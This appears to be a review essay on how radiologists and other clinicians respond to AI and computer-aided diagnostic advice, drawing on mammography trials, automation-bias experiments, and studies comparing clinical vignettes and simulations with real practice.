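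The fall in specificity means about 127 false alarms per 1,000 mammograms instead of 97. The share of positive readings that turned out to be cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%, which works out to about four cancers found per 1,000 mammograms both before and after. In an editorial quoted in MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*, Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing.

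Some evidence favoured CAD. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Gromet reports that CAD made single readers more sensitive and increased recalls only slightly. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial led by Fiona Gilbert, randomised 31,057 women. Most of them had their mammograms read both by two people without CAD, the usual practice in much of Europe, and by one person with it. Two readers found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women and one reader with CAD found 7.02, according to AuntMinnie (2008), though the recall rate was 0.5 percentage points higher with CAD.

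Gilbert's trial is good evidence that one expert with CAD can replace two readers. It is weaker evidence that CAD helps an expert, because it did not include single readers working without CAD. Lång and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which adding a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the same were true in Gilbert's trial, a single reader would have found about 6.6 per 1,000, and CAD would have added about 0.4. Fenton and colleagues could easily have missed a gain that small, but it would hardly justify 30 more false alarms per 1,000 mammograms.

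Fenton's study also had weaknesses. Only seven sites adopted CAD, adoption was not randomized, and the radiologists at those sites were still getting used to it. But Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied routine use with digital mammograms, when CAD was no longer new, and again found no gain in accuracy.

The early laboratory work correctly showed that the software could find cancers that people miss, but it did not predict that radiologists using the software would recall many more healthy women without finding more cancers. Enriched case sets probably contributed to this. Suppose CAD marks 90% of cancers but also puts a false mark on half of all normal mammograms. In a set of 100 cancers and 200 normal mammograms, 90 of the 190 marked mammograms show cancer, so a radiologist in that experiment has good reason to take every mark seriously. In screening, only about one marked mammogram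 in 80 would show cancer. A radiologist who dismissed nearly all the marks would dismiss some correct ones, while one who kept acting on them would recall a great many healthy women.

### Radiologists given wrong AI ratings

Modern AI systems learn what cancer looks like from large collections of mammograms, and they are much more accurate than the old software. Their accuracy creates a different risk, because radiologists have better reason to trust them.

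In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when radiologists trust an AI that is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing what a breast image shows and what should happen next. For each mammogram, what appeared to be an AI suggested a category. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust it, but deliberately wrong for 12 of the remaining 40, as in other diagnostic experiments with planted errors.

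| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years, were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean more unnecessary tests.

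Part of the fall comes from how the experiment was designed. As in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, nobody worked without a suggestion, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is not all harm from wrong advice. An answer also had to match the exact category to count as correct. Some neighbouring categories lead to the same decision about recall, so a radiologist could choose the wrong category without changing whether the woman would be recalled.

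*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme read 60 mammograms alone, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system's errors were real rather than invented. The researchers chose mammograms it had misread, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women whose images it had marked as suspicious.

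For the 14 cancers where the AI marked nothing in the right place, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes rested on fewer spots per second in these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47). The difference is small, but it fits the idea that they searched less thoroughly. Practice cannot explain the fall in sensitivity, since seeing the same images a second time should have made the readers better.

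By contrast, on the mammograms where the AI raised false alarms, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. Readers working alone had wanted to recall most of these healthy women, so the images must have looked suspicious to people too. Readers may have improved partly because the system showed a score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with marks scored at 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

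When the AI is right, a narrower search can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a researcher named Wolfe points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, so they may even have relied on it too little. Looking where the software points would thus help radiologists find most cancers but make them more likely to overlook the few that it misses.

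### The Swedish trial

These experiments show how radiologists respond to the AI's mistakes, but people who run screening programmes need to know whether AI helps more women than it harms. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) addressed this question in southwest Sweden, where a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. The same 16 radiologists read mammograms from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

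In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists were told to read the image before switching on the marks.

Lång and colleagues deliberately let the radiologists see the risk score from the start, because they wanted to use the effect of prevalence on behaviour to improve screening. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a mammogram was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, and one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. The AI had in effect sorted real screening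 mammograms into an enriched case set and a much larger set with almost no disease.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers and false alarms at screening and a 44% fall in the number of readings. The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which gives the final results after two years of follow-up, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which gives the number of interval cancers.

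The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times as high with AI as without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be chance. This result does not support the claim of "fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's headline. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly did, since the upper end of the interval is an 18% increase.

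The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 ÷ 420 with AI and 262 ÷ 355 without. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although randomisation should have made the underlying numbers about equal. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, in which case the women got earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues were somewhat reassured on this point because 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive and there was no increase in the least aggressive type of early, non-invasive cancer.

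That is a better record than CAD's. Lång and colleagues cite Fenton's finding that non-invasive cancers rose by 34% after CAD was introduced, with no matching rise in invasive ones, though the 34% rise was not statistically significant.

### How AI can mislead radiologists and still improve screening

The laboratory experiments and the trial are consistent with each other, because a trial averages over all the AI's advice and the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those 10, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. They would miss about three more of the 10. To offset that, they would need to find only about three more of the 90 cancers that the AI does mark, a gain of less than four percentage points. In the experiment, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the radiologists would have needed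 a gain of about 17 points on the other 26 to offset the loss.

The same arithmetic applies to the false BI-RADS ratings in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. With 30% of ratings wrong, the inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time overall. With 2% wrong, they would be right 78% of the time, even if wrong ratings misled them at the same rate. They might be misled more often if errors were that rare.

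Swedish radiologists also rejected many of the AI's warnings. The system flagged the 655 mammograms (1.2%) it rated most suspicious, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling all of them would have meant up to 400 more recalls, on top of the 1,110 in the whole group. Hernström and colleagues see this as a reason to leave the final decision with radiologists. In the German-led experiment, by contrast, inexperienced radiologists tended to follow ratings that were too high. All but two of the Swedish radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms.

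The order of work may also have protected the Swedish radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* recommends that radiologists read an image and record their impression before they see the AI's output. The Swedish radiologists came close to this by looking at the image before the AI's marks, though they already knew the risk score. In the German-led experiment, radiologists saw the AI's suggested category from the start.

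These results don't rule out over-reliance in the trial. Radiologists could have become careless with low-scoring mammograms and missed cancers there, but found enough extra cancers among the high-scoring ones to raise the total. Earlier studies allow a rough check. In them, the same version of the software gave a score of 10 to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. If that was also true of the 203 cancers found without AI among the first 80,000 women, about 20 to 26 of them would have had lower scores. Radiologists with AI found 36 cancers with lower scores, so there is no sign that they had stopped looking. But the software gave a score of 10 to fewer mammograms in the trial than planned (7.2% instead of about 10%), which would leave more cancers among the lower scores whatever the radiologists did.

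A proper test would be to run the AI on the stored mammograms of the group screened without it, then compare how many cancers radiologists found in each group among mammograms with the same low score. This would measure over-reliance in real screening without giving anyone bad advice on purpose. The researchers did not do this during the trial, but they planned to keep the images for later analysis.

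The benefit of AI help could grow or shrink as radiologists gain experience with it. Radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the trial as a whole. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more, although the change could also be due to chance. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. A reader study that lasts a few hours cannot capture such learning or over-reliance.

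Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warns in an editorial on the English experiment that radiologists who are used to a reliable system may not notice when an update to the AI or the X-ray machine makes the system less reliable (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms from women like its own patients. This would reveal a fault in the software, but the hospital would also have to test its radiologists to find out whether they still catch the AI's mistakes.

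## How closely tests match practice when no AI is involved

Few studies of medical AI observe the same clinicians both in a test and at work, as Gur and colleagues did with radiologists. Researchers who study the quality of ordinary care have made such comparisons for decades to learn whether a cheap written test can replace an expensive visit from a patient actor. Their results range from close agreement to almost none.

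### American doctors: a five-point gap

John Peabody, a physician and health researcher, led two often-cited studies comparing doctors' answers to vignettes (written cases) with their care in the clinic. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000), patient actors made unannounced visits to 20 doctors at clinics in two US veterans' hospitals. The actors presented eight cases of common problems, such as diabetes and low back pain, and afterwards reported what the doctor had done. The doctors also answered vignettes about the same eight cases, and the researchers checked the doctors' notes in the actors' medical records. *Measuring the Quality of Physician Practice by Using Clinical Vignettes* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2004) repeated the comparison with 116 doctors at four sites. Both studies scored the actors' reports, the vignette answers and the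 medical records against the same checklist of good care.

| Share of the checklist completed | 2000 (20 doctors) | 2004 (116 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by patient actors | 76.2% | 73% |
| Vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical records of the actors' visits | 65.6% | 63% |

Doctors did slightly more for the actors than they described in the vignettes, perhaps because few people write down every routine question they would ask. The three methods ranked in the same order for every disease and level of training. Peabody and colleagues conclude that vignettes are a valid way to measure the quality of practice. *Vignette Research Methodology*, a later review, reaches the same conclusion and relies largely on this work.

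But similar averages can hide large differences. Dickinson, Hrisos and colleagues (2010) point out in *Statistical considerations in a systematic review of proxy measures of clinical behaviour* that a doctor could complete half of a checklist in both settings without completing any of the same items. They list the 2000 study among those that compared only average scores, so a five-point gap doesn't show that a doctor who ordered a blood test on paper also ordered it for the actor, or that the best doctors on paper were the best in the clinic. Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009), in *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, reviewed 15 reports that compared observed behaviour with indirect measures such as medical records, and found that only four used suitable statistics.

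The doctors may also have performed better than usual during the actors' visits. According to UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), the researchers had told them that actors might visit in the coming year.

### Rural India: the know-do gap

Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea*, got a very different result from 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar, 80% of whom had no medical degree. Two interviewers described a two-year-old boy with diarrhoea to each practitioner. One answered the practitioner's questions from a script while the other wrote the questions down. They did the same for a child with pneumonia. Each practitioner also had an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a sick child who was supposedly at home. The child had diarrhoea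 in 178 of these visits and pneumonia in the other 162.

The right treatment for the diarrhoea was oral rehydration salts, a cheap powder that parents mix with water to prevent dehydration. Most practitioners recommended the salts in the interview, but few gave them to the actor. Researchers use the term "know-do gap" for this difference between what clinicians know and what they do.

| Treatment for diarrhoea | In the interview | With the actor |
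|---|---|---|
| Rehydration salts, alone or with other treatments | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Antibiotics or other potentially harmful drugs, without the salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Antibiotics or other unnecessary drugs, with or without the salts | 89.7% | 89.3% |

About nine in ten practitioners gave unnecessary drugs both in the interview and at work, according to the last row, which is the sum of the published categories. Most of them added the salts in the interview but left them out at work, which is why the second row seems to show that they gave harmful drugs far more often than they admitted. The interview therefore predicted the use of unnecessary drugs almost perfectly but greatly overstated how often practitioners gave the salts.

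For pneumonia, the share of practitioners who gave antibiotics fell from 84% in the interview to 64% with the actor. Mohanan and colleagues report little gap because they compared the share who gave a treatment without antibiotics, which was similar in the interview (11.8%) and with the actor (14.8%). That comparison leaves out practitioners who gave no treatment, whose share rose from 4.7% in the interview to 21.0% with the actor. The fall in antibiotic use may not mean worse care, because the child needed to go to hospital and the researchers did not record how many practitioners sent him there.

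The gap seen in Bihar for diarrhoea also appears in other places and for other illnesses. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes two studies in which practitioners saw an actor with symptoms of tuberculosis and, some weeks later, answered a vignette about an identical patient. They chose the right tests more often in the vignette than with the actor, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, a review, reports that most studies of this kind regularly find the gap. Single items can be exceptions. In *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice*, a study from Ethiopia, 32% of health workers named blood in the stool as something to check in a child with diarrhoea and 43% checked for it, though the difference could be due to chance.

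### What could reconcile the two results

The American doctors had years of training and worked in hospital clinics. In Bihar, the average visit about diarrhoea lasted 1.6 minutes, which left practitioners little time to do what they had described in interviews. Both groups had agreed beforehand to visits from unannounced actors, so advance warning doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers also counted different things. The American scores are averages over about 21 actions per case, while the most striking Indian result concerns one treatment. If all 21 actions counted equally, an action that every doctor described on paper but none carried out would change the average by less than five points. The American studies could therefore have missed a gap like the one in Bihar.

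Financial incentives are another possible explanation. More than half of the practitioners without a medical qualification sold drugs themselves, and antibiotics bring in nearly twice as much profit as the salts. Practitioners sell nothing in an interview, so they lose no profit by recommending the cheap treatment.

*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that tested this explanation and two others with more than 2,000 providers in 253 Indian towns. Actors again visited as parents of a two-year-old with diarrhoea. Some asked for the salts, some asked for antibiotics, and others expressed no preference. Some of those without a preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, which removed the provider's chance of a profit. In half the towns, the researchers also gave providers a six-week supply of the salts.

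Providers gave or prescribed the salts to 28% of actors who expressed no preference and 55% of those who asked for them. Removing the profit made no difference on average, though it raised the figure by 9 percentage points at pharmacies. Providers believed that only 18% of their patients wanted the salts, but household surveys found that patients preferred them to any other treatment. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this mistaken belief explains 42% of the failure to prescribe the salts, compared with 6% for lack of stock and 5% for financial incentives, which leaves nearly half unexplained.

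Effort may explain some of the remaining gap between vignettes and practice. In Bihar, practitioners who worked longer weeks asked the actors fewer questions, and those in public clinics asked far fewer than those in private ones. Mohanan and colleagues found no clear differences of this kind in the vignette interviews. A vignette seems to measure what practitioners can do when they give a case their full attention, and how often they do so at work depends on their circumstances.

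Most practitioners in Bihar already knew about the salts, so an AI tool that recommended them might change little unless it also changed what practitioners thought parents wanted.

### Level, ranking and effect

The studies so far mostly address whether a test predicts the level of performance, meaning how often clinicians do the right thing at work. A medical school may care more about ranking, meaning which clinicians are better than others. A hospital considering an AI tool mainly needs to know the effect, meaning how much the tool changes clinicians' decisions. A test can predict one of these accurately and the others poorly.

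Suppose three doctors make treatment decisions with and without an AI, both on written cases and at work. The invented figures below are the percentages of decisions they get right.

| | Written cases, no AI | Written cases, with AI | At work, no AI | At work, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 90 | 94 | 60 | 68 |
| Doctor B | 80 | 88 | 70 | 74 |
| Doctor C | 70 | 82 | 50 | 62 |
| Average | 80 | 88 | 60 | 68 |

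The test overstates the level by 20 points and wrongly ranks Doctor A above Doctor B. But it gets the average effect of the AI exactly right, at 8 points, because it flatters the doctors equally with and without the AI. In general:

effect in the test = effect at work + (overstatement with AI − overstatement without AI)

The two overstatements will not always cancel out. If the doctors ignored the AI at work, their average there would stay at 60%, and the test would overstate the effect by 8 points.

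The size of the effect also depends on whether researchers express it as a percentage of mistakes or as a number per 100 decisions. On the written cases, the AI reduced mistakes from 20 to 12 per 100 decisions, a cut of 40%. The same percentage cut at work, where doctors make 40 mistakes per 100 decisions, would prevent 16 mistakes instead of 8. So even a test that measures the effect accurately may not show how large it will be among doctors who make mistakes at a different rate without the AI.

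Wyatt's case for testing simulated decisions before a trial depends on a change having a similar effect in simulation and in practice. A know-do gap, where clinicians do less in practice than they know they should, does not refute it, because a change could still affect both knowledge and practice. The American and Indian studies don't support it either, because they compared levels of performance, not the effects of a change. To test it, researchers would have to introduce the same change in a vignette study and in practice, and then compare the two effects.

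### Ranking doctors in real and simulated emergencies

*Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) tested whether simulation ranks doctors correctly. The study followed emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at Queen's University in Canada. Each resident managed up to four staged emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest after internal bleeding, with actors as the nurse and the respiratory technician. Examiners gave each resident an entrustment score for how far they would trust them to treat such a patient with little supervision. Senior doctors used the same form to rate the residents after real resuscitations.

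For the 17 residents with enough data, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.63, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85. The group also included residents from all five years of training. Almost any test would rank most fifth-year residents above a first-year, and as Dickinson and colleagues note, a wider range of ability produces a higher correlation. Simulation might predict performance in practice much less well among residents in the same year.

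But the study may also have understated the relationship. The real emergencies differed from the staged ones, some residents had only one or two ratings from real cases, and the residents improved during the year. A closer comparison would use similar emergencies in both settings and rate each resident on them at about the same time.

Residents scored higher at work, averaging 4.19, than in simulation. Weersink and colleagues give the simulation average as 3.34, but the examiners' averages for the four scenarios range from 3.43 to 4.07, so it was probably nearer 3.7. Residents and their supervisors decided together which real cases to rate, and may have picked ones that went well. The raters also seem to have focused on different things. After real cases they often commented on leadership and dealings with families and staff, while in simulation they commented more on specific steps, such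 as starting a treatment sooner.

Other evidence on ranking is weaker. In Bihar, practitioners who showed more knowledge of diarrhoea in the interview also asked the actor more of the right questions, but there was no such link for pneumonia. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* tested primary care providers in seven Chinese cities, first with an unannounced actor and at least a week later with a matching patient on a computer. Its measure of agreement equals 1 only if everyone gets the same score both times. Agreement was 0.37 for taking a history, 0.27 for the physical examination and −0.03 for ordering tests. The measure also falls when one test gives higher scores than the other, so these figures don't reflect ranking alone. The researchers could match only 146 of the 720 visits.

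### Repeating a result on paper and on the web

The effect of a change is the most relevant of the three for AI. Treweek, Francis and colleagues (2016), in *A primary care web-based intervention modelling experiment replicated behaviour changes*, tested two ways to persuade Scottish general practitioners (GPs) to prescribe fewer antibiotics for coughs and colds. They randomly assigned 129 GPs to read a persuasive message about managing patients without antibiotics, to plan when and how they would avoid prescribing them, or to do neither. Each GP then decided what to do in eight written cases, none of which clearly called for an antibiotic.

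On average, GPs who read the message avoided antibiotics in 5.0 of the eight cases, those who made a plan in 4.9, and the others in 4.2. After adjustment for the GPs' earlier answers, the message led to 0.70 more cases without an antibiotic (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.24).

The researchers were repeating a postal experiment by Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2008), *An intervention modelling experiment to change GPs' intentions to implement evidence-based practice*. In that experiment, the same message led to 0.47 more cases without an antibiotic (0.19 to 0.74). The two results agree well, and they show that the effect on written cases is real and does not depend on whether GPs answer on paper or on a screen.

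The two experiments do not show that GPs would prescribe fewer antibiotics to patients, because neither included any patients. Both could overstate the effect, because a GP who has just read an argument against antibiotics can guess what the researchers hope to see, and no patient is asking for a prescription. Treweek and colleagues acknowledge that strong evidence linking vignettes to practice is limited, but add that the studies that have looked for a link favour using vignettes.

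Asking GPs about their intentions would have been a poor substitute for the written cases. Neither the message nor the plan clearly changed how strongly GPs intended to avoid antibiotics, and their intentions correlated only weakly (0.13) with their decisions in the cases.

### Realism and control

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* that most experiments with medical AI differ too much from practice. They asked ten dental specialists to diagnose mouth sores from photographs with the help of an AI that classifies the sores as cancer, ulcers or injuries. The researchers had meant to compare two screen designs but came to see the specialists' complaints about the experiment as the more important result.

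The specialists said they would consult such a tool occasionally, mainly for difficult cases, rather than for one photograph after another. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an unbroken run of cases can make people complacent, so some of the over-reliance in experiments may come from their design. The photographs also left out facts that a dentist would use, such as whether the patient smokes or wears braces. Counting correct answers does not measure how confident the dentist was or how much harm a mistake would do. The researchers recommend longer studies, fuller cases and measures that clinicians help to choose.

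These are real differences from practice, but the study did not observe the specialists at work, so it can't show which differences would change the results. The claim that dentists would save the tool for difficult cases is itself a prediction from an interview.

The main argument for artificial experiments is that researchers can isolate causes by controlling the conditions. Suppose dentists correctly judge 90% of easy sores without help, and AI raises their accuracy on difficult ones from 50% to 60%. If they use it only for the difficult ones, a clinic's records will show 60% accuracy with the AI and 90% without it, so the tool will look harmful even though it helps. An experiment can avoid this mistake by randomly deciding which cases come with AI advice.

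A test can sometimes be both realistic and controlled. The Indian trial was both, because the providers thought they were serving an ordinary parent while the researchers decided what the parent said. According to an account of the trial in Global Health NOW (2024), the actors changed only the preference they expressed. Researchers can also add a patient's age and smoking history to a vignette without losing any control, provided that everyone sees them. Letting participants choose when to open the AI brings back the problem of easy and difficult cases, but researchers can avoid it by randomising who has access to the tool and comparing all the decisions of both groups.

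Researchers can send unannounced actors only with complaints that put nobody at risk, and actors cannot fake some physical signs, such as a tumour in the mouth.

### What most tests leave out

Interruptions are rare in experiments. At work, a phone call may interrupt a doctor between reading the AI's advice and ordering the treatment, and a doctor who returns in a hurry may accept the advice without checking it. But interruptions also break up the long runs of similar cases that may make people complacent, so tests without them could understate or overstate how much doctors over-rely on AI.

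Repeated use is also missing from most tests, which last an hour or two. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials in which an algorithm assisted people, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the tool. The researchers divide the overall effect into two parts:

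overall effect = effect at first use + effect of getting used to the tool

If an AI tool improves doctors' decisions by 8 points on the first day, but after three months they check its advice less carefully and lose 5 points, the overall effect is 3 points. A short test would report something close to 8. The later change could also be a gain if doctors learn when the tool tends to be wrong. To measure both the immediate effect and the later change, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. The results of clinicians who lose the tool partway through would also show whether their own skills had changed.

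Participants in a test cannot be sued for their answers. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports an experiment in which mock jurors judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem, jurors sided with the patient in 72.9% of the brain cases and 78.7% of the cancer cases, more often than when the AI had missed it too. Fewer jurors sided with the patient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. These trials were also simulated, so real jurors might decide differently. But a radiologist who fears such a verdict may order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even after judging it a false alarm. Experiments would then overstate how often doctors reject wrong warnings in practice.

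Responsibility for a patient is the hardest feature of practice to reproduce in a test, and its effect is difficult to predict. It might make clinicians more careful, which would fit the finding by Gur and colleagues that radiologists did better in the clinic. But the practitioners in Bihar gave worse treatment when they believed that a child was ill. Other pressures may have contributed, since they also had other patients to see and faced a father who might want stronger medicine.
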